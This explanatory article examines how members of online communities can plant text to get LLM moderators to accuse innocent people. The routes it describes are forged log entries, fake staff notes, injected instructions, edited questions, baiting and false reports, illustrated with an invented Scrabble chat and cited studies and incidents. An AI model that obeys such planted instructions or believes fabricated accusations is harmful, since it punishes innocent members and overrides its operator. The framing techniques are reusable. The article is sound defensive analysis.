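# How planted text in chat logs can make LLM moderators accuse innocent members

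## What does an LLM moderator read, and what can it do?

An LLM moderator is a large language model (LLM) that reads what members of an online community write and judges whether they have broken its rules. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to follow written instructions. Communities on the chat service Discord, the discussion site Reddit and private game servers now use LLMs for work previously done by volunteer moderators and keyword filters. When the model reports a violation, other software can warn the member, delete the message or ban the account, in some systems before any person reviews the case.

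Members write the text that the model judges, and some of them have a stake in the result. A member can write a message to mislead the moderator (planted text) and get an innocent member (the target) accused. Whether this can work in a given community depends first on whose text the model reads, and the amount of harm depends on what the software does with the model's answer.

### How the text reaches the model

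The operator, the person or team running the bot, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that describe the model's task and usually include the rules. *LLMod*, an open-source Discord moderation bot by the developer GlemNL, provides a two-sentence sample that tells the model it is a Discord moderation assistant and instructs it to determine whether messages contain disrespectful content. Operators can replace the sample with their own text. When there is something to judge, the bot's code adds the transcript, which is the chat log with its names, times and messages. The model reads all of this as a single sequence of text and writes an answer. Ordinary code then extracts the decision from the answer and carries it out, for example by asking Discord to delete a message.

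Role tags in the sequence mark whether a stretch of text comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train their models to give the operator's text priority over the user's. But the tags are part of the same sequence as everything else, so the priority depends on what the model learned in training, and no separate software enforces it.

Role tags also fit group chat poorly. Sample code for Discord and Telegram bots from the hosting company Railway sends the member's message to the model under the role "user". A moderator that sent 25 messages from nine people this way would put them all under that one tag, with the members' names as ordinary text. Some providers offer a separate field for the speaker's name, but the developer of llmcord, a Discord chatbot on GitHub, lists only OpenAI's and xAI's interfaces as supporting it. With any other provider, the bot has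 to write the names into the text, and members can type names in their own messages too.

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text in the material it is processing as an instruction. For example, a member writes in the chat that the moderator must ban Ben, and the model obeys. A member could also get Ben banned without giving any instruction, by writing a false story about what he did that the model believes. The term "planted text" covers both the instruction and the false story.

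A flag is the model's finding that a named member broke a rule. A penalty is the resulting action, such as a deleted message, a timeout (a period in which the member cannot post) or a ban. The operator's code turns flags into penalties, and the operator decides whether a person must approve them first.

A false positive is a harmless message that the model flags. A false accusation is a flag against a member who did not break the rule, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. The two usually occur together, but if somebody posts a genuine threat and the model names the wrong member as its author, the accusation is false even though the message deserved a flag.

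### Judging each message alone

The simplest design gives the model one message at a time. Api3, a blockchain project, has built such a bot for its community. Whenever a member sends or edits a message, the bot passes it to Anthropic's model Claude, together with a prompt from a special channel. Checking edits keeps members from evading review by posting a harmless message and then rewriting it. If Claude finds a violation, the bot can delete the message, time out the author and log what it did. Moderators can then react to the log entry with one emoji to undo the action or another to ban the member. Deletion and timeout can therefore happen before any person has seen the case, but a moderator has to decide on a ban.

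In this design, the author of a message writes nearly all the text that affects the verdict, and authors want to look innocent. Someone who wants Ben banned can do little, because the moderator judges an accusation against Ben separately, as the accuser's message. Other members' text can still enter Ben's case if he quotes it or if the bot includes the message he was replying to. Ordinary members might also influence verdicts if they could post in the channel that holds the prompt, so an Api3 moderator would want to make sure they cannot.

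The drawback of this design is that the model has no information about the situation. "You're dead at seven" may be a threat or a reference to the time of a match.

### Judging a batch of recent messages

A bot can show the model the conversation to help it catch problems that no single message reveals, such as subtle harassment or several members ganging up on one. GlemNL's bot does this in addition to checking for disrespectful messages. It keeps up to 25 messages, none older than 60 minutes, and analyses the conversation every 300 seconds.

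With those settings, a message in a quiet channel can stay in the window for the full hour and pass through about twelve analyses. In a channel with more than five messages a minute, 25 new messages arrive before the next analysis is due, and some messages drop out of the window without the model ever seeing them in context. Penalties are mild because LLMod can so far only post warnings. GlemNL lists deletion, timeouts and bans among the planned features.

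*AiModeration*, a plugin for Minecraft servers distributed on the site Hangar, sends the chat to a model after every 20 lines and applies the warning, kick or ban that the model suggests, without human review. The model appears to see each batch without the earlier ones, so it would judge a quarrel that spans two batches in separate parts. Modcord, another Discord bot, also judges recent messages together. Its developer claims, in Discord Bot List's *Modcord Discord Bot*, that the model understands sarcasm and inside jokes and therefore produces fewer false positives than keyword matching, but offers no measurements.

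A batch moderator reads messages from everyone who has spoken recently, including the accused member, the accuser, their friends and bystanders. The model has to work out from the text alone who said what to whom, and which remarks about a member are true. A batch of 20 or 25 messages is small enough that one person typing quickly can write most of it.

### Summarising one member's history

In the third design, the operator collects one member's posts over a long period and asks the model for a summary or a judgement of the person. A moderator might use this to find out whether a member has been a problem for months, which a window of 25 messages cannot show. Volunteer moderators have done this by giving a member's comment history to a general-purpose model. Some bots may eventually do it routinely, and GlemNL's planned features include a user reputation system.

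Here the member under judgement wrote most of the text, but without expecting anyone to read it as a single document, and the posts they were answering are usually missing. Other people's words still get in through quotations in the member's comments, and through reports or moderators' notes if the operator includes them. Reports come from people who want something to happen, and some are false. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Reddit's own announcements, records that in September 2026 Reddit began to suppress false self-harm reports because people were using them to spam others and clog moderators' queues. The file can also include an earlier summary, and if that summary was wrong, the next judgement starts from the mistake.

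### Keyword filters and Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit offers the clearest example of why moderators might use LLMs. It has more than 100,000 active communities, most of them run by volunteers. For years, their main automatic help has been Automoderator, or Automod, which looks for words, phrases and patterns that moderators specify. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), Automod saves moderators time and may spare them some mental strain, but people still have to clean up after it. In IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called it "hard to learn, hard to maintain, and heavily dependent on brittle keyword matching".

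The criticism of keyword filters is fair. A filter with "kill" on its list flags every player who talks about killing a monster, and it misses "I know which bus your daughter takes". An LLM can tell the game talk from the threat. It can also apply a rule written in plain prose, which the whole moderation team can read and correct, whereas an Automod configuration may make sense only to the person who wrote it.

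Reddit's Rules Hub uses an LLM to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's rule. Reddit opened it to more communities in early August 2026, after testing it with about 700 for several months. According to Reddit's description, quoted in Hutchinson's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026), moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether a violation goes to their queue, to a filter or straight to removal. They can preview a rule's effect before switching it on, and later inspect logs to see why it triggered. Posts and comments can be removed without any human review (Android Authority, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026). Hutchinson expects that false positives may increase as moderators assess less content directly, though Reddit has promised to keep a high level of human oversight.

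Reddit has released Rules Hub gradually. According to the changelogs Releasebot reprints, the August release covered communities created on or after July 5. From September 9, Reddit extended it to communities with no Automod configuration and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. Reddit also said it had improved the model, and that some rules that had been off might now turn on, after a message to the affected communities. The October 8 changelog has no entry for Rules Hub, and the collection, which runs to November 3, contains no announcement of the site-wide release Reddit had planned for later in 2026.

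Large and complicated communities will probably wait longest, because Reddit told reporters in August that it was not ready to replace existing systems there. Reddit plans to retire only the enforcement part of Automod. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit promised to leave current workflows alone until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

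It is less clear which of the three designs Rules Hub follows. The tool evaluates individual posts and comments, which suggests the first, but Reddit presents it as handling context. Reddit does not state in its August and September changelogs how much of the surrounding thread the model reads, and the press reports of the launch do not include this either. This matters because other people's replies can affect the verdict on a member's comment only if the model sees them.

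Speed is the other attraction. Reddit runs a separate site-wide system against hate and violence, and in July 2026 it reported that automation had cut the average time between detection and enforcement from hours to under five seconds. It also reported more than 40% fewer false positives, but did not publish the starting rate. A response within seconds matters a lot to someone receiving threats, and volunteers who have jobs and need sleep cannot provide it.

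Unlike a keyword filter, which checks one message against a list, a model that reads the conversation also considers what other members say about that message. It needs this context to tell a joke from a threat, so other members' text becomes part of the evidence.

### An example log

The following invented log comes from a small Discord community that plays Scrabble online. One of its rules forbids members to threaten each other.

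| No. | Time | Member | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:02 | Ana | Scrabble at eight, is everyone still in? |
| 2 | 19:03 | Ben | Yes. I'm going to destroy you tonight, Ana. |
| 3 | 19:04 | Ana | You said that last week and lost by ninety points. |
| 4 | 19:06 | Cal | Ben hasn't beaten anyone since March. |
| 5 | 19:07 | Ben | Keep talking, Cal. You're next. |
| 6 | 19:09 | Cal | Fine, but I'm choosing the dictionary. |

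Nobody here has broken the rule, so the correct result is no flag, and flagging Ben for a threat would be a false accusation. He is boasting about a board game, as messages 1 and 3 make clear. A keyword filter with "destroy" on its list would still flag message 2. A model that judged message 5 alone would see "You're next" without the game that explains it. A summary of Ben's history would put messages 2 and 5 side by side, without Ana's teasing in between. A batch moderator would have the best chance of getting it right because it would read all six messages, though Ana and Cal wrote four of them.

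## How can one member's words get another member flagged?

The attacker here is an ordinary member of the community. He can post, edit and delete messages, reply to other people, choose his display name and file reports. He cannot see the system prompt, change the rules or read the moderator's logs. He probably knows a model does the moderating, since the bot appears in the member list and may post warnings in public. In the Scrabble log, Cal is the attacker and Ben is the target.

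Most research on fooling LLM moderators studies people who want to get abusive posts through, rather than people who want to get another member flagged. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has an ordinary account, knows nothing about the system's internals and sees only its verdicts. Using typographic tricks and three queries per post, their attack kept detection below 1% on thirteen moderation systems, while human readers recognised the abuse more than 86% of the time.

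Cal has about the same powers as an evader but the opposite aim. An evader needs readers to understand a message that the moderator misses. Cal needs the moderator to believe something about Ben, and it hardly matters if the other members find it ridiculous. Members can still report abuse that gets past the moderator, but if Cal succeeds, Ben's message or Ben himself disappears, and the others may assume he deserved it. An evader can also test wordings on his own posts, whereas Cal has to experiment on Ben, and his failed attempts stay in the log under his own name unless he deletes them.

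Cal could get another member flagged in at least six ways. Five make small changes to the Scrabble log, and the sixth changes only what the model reads alongside it.

### Hearsay and invented quotations

Suppose Cal writes in message 6, "Ben threatened me yesterday. He said he'd come to my house." The model reads this accusation in the same batch as "I'm going to destroy you tonight" and "You're next", and those lines start to look like confirmation. It may flag Ben for a threat and cite message 5 as evidence, although Cal's accusation changed how it interpreted the chat. Cal could also make up a quote and say that Ben posted it earlier.

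The model knows nothing about Ben beyond the log, so it cannot weigh the story against his character. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test of LLM judges in a comparable position, using news reports about invented people. The small open model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the lies when given one report and 71% when given three reprints. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. Both ignored a note that the copies shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account, but Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the lies on a single report. The judges accepted lies and truths about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had little information besides the reports. A model may be more sceptical of a quarrel in chat than of a news item, but Cal's story would probably still be more likely to be believed if two friends repeated it.

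A moderator that judges each message alone is fairly safe from this, while one that judges messages in batches is fully exposed. A summary of Ben's history is exposed if the file includes reports or notes from other people. Repeated summarizing can then turn hearsay into fact, so that "Cal says Ben threatened him" becomes "Ben has threatened members." *FACTWASH* (2026), a study of how AI rewriting causes this change in stored memory, suggests that a second model may not catch it. An LLM judge had to decide whether each stored note would mislead a later reader. On notes from a real system, it missed fourteen of the twenty that a human had marked as misleading. It tended to pass a note if the core claim had survived.

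The raw log shows Cal's message under his own account and contains nothing from Ben that matches the quotation. This disproves the accusation if Ben supposedly wrote the words in the same channel. The log doesn't cover private messages or voice calls, so a careful liar would claim Ben made the threat in one of those.

A forwarded Discord message keeps the original text but omits its author, according to *Message Resource*, Discord's developer documentation for messages. Cal could therefore forward a stranger's threat and say that Ben wrote it. The text would be genuine, but the model would have only Cal's word for who wrote it. The forward includes the IDs of the original message and channel, but these help only if the bot can read that channel.

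### A message laid out like someone else's

If a bot writes names and times into the text it gives the model, Cal can send a single message that contains a line break followed by a fake log entry. The entry copies the bot's layout and puts Ben's name on a threat Ben never made. Other members see one odd message from Cal, but in the model's input it looks like an entry by Cal followed by an entry by Ben. The model can then flag Ben for an explicit threat and quote it word for word.

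Cal cannot see the prompt, so he has to guess the layout, but there are a limited number of ways to arrange a name and a time. The imitation may not need to be exact, since the review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) found that models mix up speakers in group conversations even when nobody is trying to confuse them. Cal could also change his display name to Ben's, a cruder method that would work if the transcript identifies members only by display name.

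This is mainly a danger to batch moderators. A bot that judges one message at a time gets the sender's identity from Discord, so at worst it punishes Cal for the threat he wrote in Ben's name. This protects Ben only if the operator doesn't let the model name the offender. If the operator compiles a history file for each account, Ben's file will contain only his own posts, so it will leave out the forged entry unless the operator also includes the surrounding replies.

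The forgery is easy to expose afterwards. Discord stores each message's identifier and author separately from its text, so the raw record shows one message by Cal and none by Ben. The exception is messages that arrive through a webhook, an automated connection that some communities use to copy in chat from another service. Discord fills the author field of these messages with the webhook's own identifier, name and picture, so if Ben takes part this way, there is no account of his to check.

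### Instructions and fake moderator's notes

Cal can also address the moderator directly. Cal might order it to flag Ben or, more subtly, post what looks like a note from the community's staff, stating that they have already reviewed Ben's messages and found them threatening. If the moderator takes the note as genuine, it flags Ben and may give the staff's supposed decision as its reason.

A planted note that makes an unverified claim about a member, and appears to come from someone with authority, may succeed where a planted order fails. A model can learn to disregard orders in the chat, but it can't disregard the information there because it needs that information to moderate.

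The planted order relies on one person's text affecting how the model handles other people's. Yue and Yao (2025) tested this outside moderation in *Efficient but Vulnerable*. They put five questions into one prompt, as if from different users, and added to one of them an instruction about how to answer all five. GPT-4o followed the instruction for 92.5% of the questions on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 69.8%. Results were similar with batches of ten. The instruction worked best in the first question, and better in the last than in the middle. In a rolling window of recent chat, a message enters at the end and leaves from the start, so it passes through both the last and first positions.

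Those models were from 2024 and were answering mathematics and reading questions. Adding an instruction to treat each question independently brought Claude's rate below 2%, so a recent model with a careful prompt would probably resist a blunt command.

If each prompt contains only one message, Cal's text mainly affects the verdict on Cal. A history file that contains real moderators' notes is a good place to hide a false note, but Cal would first have to get his text into the file, perhaps through a report. The raw log shows that Cal sent the message, and the server's list of roles shows that he is not a moderator. If he deletes the message after another member is flagged, only a copy that the bot saved will show why the model made that decision.

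### Changing the question after the answer

Suppose Cal asks "Are you bringing the big dictionary?" at 19:06 and Ben replies "Yes, of course." If Cal later edits his question to "Did you send Ana those threats?", Ben appears to confess. Ben's reply is unchanged, and a model that reports an admission has read the current text correctly. One developer believes somebody got him suspended from Discord this way, as he recounts in *The Discord Exploit That Weaponized My 'Yes' Into a Child Safety Ban* (2025).

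Whether Cal's edit can get Ben flagged by an LLM moderator depends on when the bot reads the messages. A batch bot that saves messages as they arrive and ignores edits will still have the dictionary question, but one that fetches them when an analysis is due will get the new version. A single-message moderator judges Ben's answer when he posts it, before the edit. Api3's bot does check again after an edit, but it rechecks only Cal's edited message. The danger is greatest when a bot summarizes Ben's history, because it may read his answer months after he posted it. That danger arises only if the file includes the questions Ben was answering, since "Yes, of course" means nothing alone.

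The raw log supports only part of Ben's defence. Discord provides the time of a message's last edit but not its earlier wording, so the log can show that Cal changed his question after Ben answered it. The original question is lost unless the bot kept a copy.

Some systems have let the accuser alter the context while making the report. Minecraft players can report chat messages, with the surrounding conversation as evidence, and Ada's conference talk *Gaslight, Gatekeep, Girlboss* describes a bug that let the reporter change that conversation. Mojang, the game's developer, responded by having the software verify the order of messages cryptographically, according to its *Minecraft Java Edition 1.19.1 Pre-Release 4*. Mojang's *Addressing Player Chat Reporting Tool* explains that human investigators review these reports, so false context can mislead people too.

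### Baiting

Cal asks "What will you do if I take the last blank tile?" and Ben answers "I'll murder you." Everyone laughs. Cal then deletes his question, and Ben's reply now looks like a death threat in the log. Flagging Ben would be a false accusation because his words broke no rule in their original context. If Cal had instead goaded Ben into a threat Ben meant, the flag would be correct, regardless of Cal's role.

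The moderator that judges each message alone does worst here. Cal does not need to delete the question, because the model never sees it. *POC Real Time Moderation Bot*, a user's sketch on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives a similar example. The message "nah i will murder you" counts as a threat when read alone, but a second model that also received the earlier messages about a game of Halo judged it safe.

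A batch moderator would normally understand the joke, but Cal can prevent this by provoking Ben in another channel or a private message, deleting the provocation, or waiting until it has dropped out of the window. A history summary usually lacks the messages that Ben was answering, so it can mislead a moderator even if Cal does none of this. People had the same worry about Minecraft. A user's report on Mojang's bug tracker describes a scripted conversation that leads the victim to type certain messages. Pro Game Guides reported that a plugin could hide messages before a report, making a harmless sentence look worthy of a ban.

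The remaining log is accurate. Ben's account did post the quoted words, so an operator who checks the quotation will conclude that the flag is sound. If Ben used the reply function, Discord returns an empty value for the deleted message, which at least shows that something is missing. If he typed his answer as an ordinary message, the log doesn't show that anything was deleted.

### False reports and reviewer comments

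In the last route, the six messages don't change. Cal reports message 5 and claims that "You're next" refers to a threat Ben has been making all week. If the operator's code attaches the report to the case, the model reads Cal's interpretation along with the log and may mistake a boast for a threat.

Some systems also let a human reviewer comment on the model's verdict, then ask the model to reconsider. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fabricated comments in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*. They call it smearing when a comment argues that harmless content is abusive in order to reverse a correct "harmless" verdict. In one of their two collections, a comment that contradicted the verdict with almost no justification cut Gemini 2.5's accuracy on harmless posts from 80% to 47%.

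The tests used single posts, and ordinary members normally can't write reviewers' comments. But if the code presents members' reports to the model the same way as reviewers' comments, Cal's report has as much influence as a reviewer's comment.

All three designs are vulnerable once they accept report text, because an attacker can plant text in a report regardless of which chat messages the model reads. An investigator can find the evidence in the record of reports, if the operator keeps one that shows who filed each report and what they wrote. The raw chat log will not help, because every message in it is genuine.

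### Mass reporting and errors nobody provoked

Mass false reporting relies on numbers. In an unresolved ticket, *Player Reporting system vulnerable to automated mass-report botting leading to unfair bans*, a Minecraft player claims that a script sending more than a hundred reports can get a player banned without human verification, which contradicts Mojang's assurance that investigators review every report. Software that bans after a set number of reports doesn't need to read them. Cal's methods work by misleading a reader, and a single message can be enough. Mass reporting may also mislead a model that reads the reports, because the experiments with reprinted news suggest that some models would find the repetition of one accusation convincing.

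A model can also accuse Ben when nobody is trying to frame him. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared LLM labels with human ones on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Changing "you" to "they" in harmless replies deep inside threads lowered Haiku's flag rate on them from 28% to 20%. Showing the model the comment that each reply answered did not remove the bias. Both of Ben's boasts are in the second person. Someone who draws him into a long argument would presumably raise his chances of a flag without writing anything false, which makes baiting hard to distinguish from ordinary model error.

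Automated moderation errors can affect many people. Between May and July 2026, Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images such as spreadsheets and chessboards, and the flags bypassed human review, according to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026). Discord attributed the false positives to a system that matches content against known harmful material, in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so this was not a case of an LLM misreading a conversation.

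Planted text lets an attacker choose which member is wrongly flagged, whereas unprovoked errors fall on anyone who happens to write the wrong kind of message. Unprovoked errors will show up when an operator tests the moderator on ordinary chat, but a moderator that does well on that test may still be easy to mislead with planted text.

### The same problem in security logs

Corporate security teams have faced a version of this problem. They use LLMs to summarise logs of network activity, and outsiders write part of those logs. For example, the log of a failed login includes whatever the stranger typed as a username.

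Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume an attacker who knows that an LLM reads the logs but has not seen its prompt, which is roughly Cal's position. They generated 200 log entries for each task, 120 of them recording attacks, and added planted text to one field of each malicious entry. With a simple prompt, gpt-4o-mini never obeyed a blunt command to classify an attack as harmless, but it classified attacks as harmless in 68% of cases when the text claimed the authority of a security administrator. Text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded in only 17% of classifications but spoiled 96% of summaries. Those summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, but rarely called the event harmless.

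Based on this study, a false staff note should work better for Cal than an order, and a forged entry may do the most harm where the model writes a summary. But the study covers only one older model, and its attackers were hiding their own activity, whereas Cal wants to fabricate someone else's.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a blog post by the security company LevelBlue, describes a test that comes closer to framing an innocent machine. The tester made a failed login attempt with instructions to the model in the account name and domain fields. The model's summary then named the payroll workstation as the source of the attempt, while the raw event still held the true machine name and address. An analyst who read only the summary would have investigated payroll first. This was one demonstration on an undisclosed model, so it doesn't show how often the trick works.

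*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an automated system for investigating intrusions, proposes that designers assume from the start that adversaries can write text that appears verbatim in the logs. It also warns that fabricated evidence would carry the authority of a system that analysts trust because its other findings are sound. A volunteer moderator who has approved a month of accurate flags might well approve the one against Ben without opening the log. One advantage of chat over security logs is that Cal is a known member with an account history, and other people were in the channel when he wrote.

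### Which designs are exposed

The table assumes a simple bot that writes members' names into the text and does not check the model's answer.

| Route | Each message alone | Batch of recent messages | One member's history | Trace in the raw log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay or invented quotation | Little exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the file includes reports or notes | Cal's message, and no matching message by Ben |
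| Message laid out like Ben's | Little exposed, unless the model names the offender | Exposed | Exposed only if the file includes other members' text | One message, with Cal as its author |
| Instruction or fake staff note | Little exposed, unless the model names the offender | Exposed | Exposed if Cal's text gets into the file | Cal's message, and his lack of a moderator role |
| Question edited after the answer | Little exposed, because the bot judged Ben's answer before the edit | Exposed if the bot reads the current text | Exposed if the file includes the questions | An edit time later than Ben's answer, without the old wording |
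| Baiting | Most exposed | Exposed if the provocation is deleted, elsewhere or too old | Exposed | Ben's real words, and sometimes an empty reference to a deleted message |
| False report or reviewer comment | Exposed if the model reads it | Exposed if the model reads it | Exposed if the model reads it | None, because the evidence is in the report record |

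## What has happened on real platforms?

Nobody appears to have published a documented case of planted text making an LLM moderator punish an innocent member. Some real cases come close. One developer blames an edited question for his Discord suspension but cannot prove it. On the federated forums Lemmy and PieFed, an administrator cited an LLM's assessment as the reason for a ban, though nobody had tampered with what the model read. The software behind Discord's wrongful bans of 2026 compares images and does not read chat.

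### A Discord ban that may have followed an edited question

On October 17, 2025, Discord sent a software developer who writes as Seuros two notices of child safety violations, three minutes apart. It suspended him for 24 hours and put two strikes on his account that last until October 2027. In *The Discord Exploit That Weaponized My 'Yes' Into a Child Safety Ban*, he blames a stranger who had messaged him shortly before. The stranger asked dull questions about his work, and he gave answers like "yes" and "no". Seuros believes the stranger then rewrote the questions so that his answers looked like confessions, and reported the conversation.

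He arrived at this explanation nine days after the ban. In his first post, *The Day Discord Vibe-Coded Me Into Their Epstein Files* (2025), he suggested that a filter might have misunderstood his discussion of "child processes" (programs started by another program), that the ban might have been related to a quarrel months earlier with someone who claimed to be 14, or that a trainee at Discord might have clicked on the wrong account. He wrote then that he would never know. On October 26 he watched a video about the edited-question trick by the YouTuber No Text To Speech, remembered the stranger's messages, and added an update saying he had found out what happened.

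The video gave Seuros a theory that fits, but no evidence about his own case. He had already deleted the conversation on his side, he does not remember the exact questions, and he never saw the text Discord acted on. Discord rejected his appeal on October 25 without telling him which message was at fault or which rule it broke. He assumes the reviewers ignored the edit times, but he cannot know what they looked at.

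Other people describe the same trick, though their reports add less evidence than they seem to. R4shSec, relying on the same video, writes in *Discord Child Safety Bans* that malicious members edit messages or coax a target into typing a number such as 12, which can then pass for an age. In a thread on Discord's support forum, *My account was Disabled for being underaged?*, one user recalls answering "12" when somebody asked how many eggs are in a dozen, and then having the same trouble as the member who started the thread, whose account Discord had disabled. The user thinks the attacker doctored an image of the chat.

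A doctored image should not have worked if Discord followed the practice its staff described in an undated reply, which another user copied into *Very Confused on how to handle reports to discord*. The staff wrote that they could not use screenshots or bot logs to verify content, and that deleted messages were gone from Discord's servers. An edited question fits that practice better, because the false text would be in Discord's own records. The practice would also hurt a victim whose bot had saved the original question. That log would be the best evidence of innocence, but Discord would refuse to look at it if it treats appeals the way it treated that report.

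Discord does not appear to have answered Seuros publicly or announced a fix. He says it dealt with the age version of the trick after an earlier video but left the underlying weakness in place. Discord's rules forbid what he describes, under a March 2024 policy against reports that use demonstrably untrue information to manipulate its staff (Discord, 2024). It is unclear whether a language model played a part in the decision. In a guide to reporting, Discord (2024) told members that it combines automated and human review, but it did not describe the automated part.

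Discord granted 776 of 36,622 appeals in child safety cases, or 2.1%, in the first half of 2024, according to its transparency report. Seuros takes this to mean that innocent people almost never win, but the rate would also be low if most of those who appealed were guilty.

There is fairly good evidence that Discord punished Seuros without explaining why, but weak evidence of what led to the punishment. An edited question and an ordinary false positive are both plausible explanations.

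### An LLM's opinion of a forum member

Lemmy and PieFed are programs for running discussion forums similar to Reddit. Anybody can host a server, often called an instance, and the servers exchange posts, so members of one can talk to members of another. Volunteers moderate most instances.

In May 2026 PieFed's developers published *AI-assisted moderation in the fediverse is happening. Now what?*, in which a critic accused moderators on some popular instances of secretly profiling members. Moderators had used a script to collect a member's comments, then asked GPT-5.3-mini, an OpenAI model, to "analyze this content for evidence of" a particular political ideology and to identify related tropes. The model returned several pages, concluding that the member was clearly aligned with the ideology and that the pattern was "not accidental or isolated". The critic removed the names of the ideology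 and everyone involved.

The critic objected that nobody had told members about this or given them a chance to opt out, and that untrained volunteers were using a powerful tool without supervision. There were also privacy questions, such as how long moderators would keep the assessments and whether OpenAI would train on the comments. Several readers replied that their own instances should cut ties with any instance that did this.

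An administrator of one of the instances replied in a Lemmy discussion that the script only downloads public comments, using an ordinary member's account, and saves moderators from paging through them by hand. They had given the file to an LLM a handful of times. A couple of the summaries agreed with their own assessment and a couple were "way off base", so they trusted the summaries very little and had no plans to use them regularly. They said that nobody was scanning members automatically, that moderators investigated only after a report came in, and that a person made every decision.

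The critic called this a lie and pointed to the instance's moderation log, where the administrator had linked one of the assessments as the reason for a ban. The administrator admitted it, saying that the assessment had been one of the first tests and matched their own view of the member. Someone who appears to be the critic later accepted that the assessment was broadly right about the member's politics.

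This is not a known false accusation, because whether the member broke a rule depends on what the instance prohibits, and the dispute did not settle that. The two sides also contradict each other less than their tone suggests, since someone can distrust LLM summaries in general and still cite one that agrees with them. But an administrator who uses a summary only when it confirms what they already think learns nothing from it. The summary mainly makes the ban look better supported to people who follow the link and find pages of orderly analysis, with no mention of the summaries that were wrong.

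The wording of the request also matters. A moderator who asks for evidence of an ideology is not asking for evidence against it, or whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion, and a file of several hundred comments will nearly always contain something that fits. Suppose a moderator of the Scrabble community asked an LLM for evidence that Ben threatens people. The LLM could accurately quote "I'm going to destroy you tonight" and "You're next". If the moderator instead asked what Ben usually writes about, the LLM would answer that he writes about Scrabble.

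The critic asked whether a neutral request to evaluate someone's political opinions would give different results from a request to "find evidence we can use to ban them". The second wording is a paraphrase, and the prompt in the post does not mention a ban. Nobody in the dispute seems to have made the comparison, though it would have been easy. The moderators could have asked the model the neutral question and then asked it for evidence of the opposite ideology. If the model had attributed both ideologies to the member, its first assessment would have been very weak evidence of the member's views.

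The file also left out the comments the member was replying to, as such histories usually do, so the model had to guess whether a remark was sincere, sarcastic or a summary of someone else's argument.

In this case the moderator's own question pushed the model toward a guilty verdict. A false report could lead to the same kind of question. If Cal complains privately that Ben is threatening people, a conscientious moderator might ask the model for evidence of threats by Ben, and Cal would have indirectly shaped the prompt.

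Another administrator in the discussion had tried something closer to a real LLM moderator, using a small model on their own hardware. They built a separate version for each rule. The one for calls to violence at first answered only true or false, but it produced so many false positives and false negatives that they switched to a score from 0 to 10 and reviewed everything that scored 7 or more. They abandoned the project in less than a day because it was slow and still unreliable. A larger model would probably have done better.

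### Discord's wrongful bans over pictures of grids

From May to July 2026, Discord wrongly banned users over pictures such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. No attacker or language model was involved, but the case is useful because Discord described what went wrong between the flag and the penalty.

When the matching software flags an image, it is supposed to pause the member's uploads until someone on Discord's Trust & Safety team has reviewed the image. According to a company statement quoted by Windows Central, a bug banned the account instead and stopped the ban from being lifted automatically. GMX (2026) adds that the bans stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts". Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May onwards and 200 more over one weekend in July.

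The OECD entry on the incident, an AI-generated summary, gives a different sequence, in which the flags bypassed human review. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) is closer to Discord's explanation. It describes upload restrictions that turned into bans, and a system that did not restore accounts after they were cleared.

Discord did not explain why images of grids in particular led to bans. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) reports a Reddit user's suggestion that the software uses perceptual hashing. This technique turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on its brightness relative to its neighbours. Two images with similar values count as a match. The process turns a chessboard, like many other things, into a regular pattern of light and dark, which may be why unrelated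 pictures matched.

This shows that a correct judgement can fail to protect an innocent member if the code that carries out penalties is faulty, which could happen even in a community with an excellent LLM moderator. It doesn't show how well an LLM reads a conversation. Discord took about two months to acknowledge the problem publicly. The company says it has unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central notes that users attached a correction to Discord's post on X disputing this.

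Windows Central also points out that 8,000 accounts are very few compared with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. But most of those users never had an image flagged, so a better measure of the system would be how many of the people it flagged were innocent. Discord's statement does not include that number.

An earlier accident on Discord looks more like an attack, because one account's post seems to have gotten other people banned. In January 2025, an announcement in the server of the game Marvel Rivals apparently triggered Discord's child safety filters and led to a wave of bans, TechIssuesToday reported. Discord acknowledged the mistake and offered the people it had wrongly banned three months of its paid subscription. Seuros writes that some of them had posted nothing and were only members of the server.

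### Are deliberate attacks documented?

People have framed others on purpose, but in the documented cases the moderators were not LLMs. The best precedent comes from Roblox, a platform on which users build games for each other. According to *2022 chat vulnerability incident*, a page on the fan-written Roblox Wiki, malicious developers built games that posted rule-breaking messages under the names of players who joined. Attackers then mass-reported these players, and Roblox punished the victims because its moderation system attributed the messages to them. One user received a seven-day ban this way in November 2021, and the main incident began around July 17, 2022. The weakness had existed in theory since 2016.

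Cal's forged log entry would still be recorded under his own account. But the Roblox attackers controlled a game's code, and the platform itself apparently accepted the false name. Checking who wrote a message does not help if the record of authorship is wrong.

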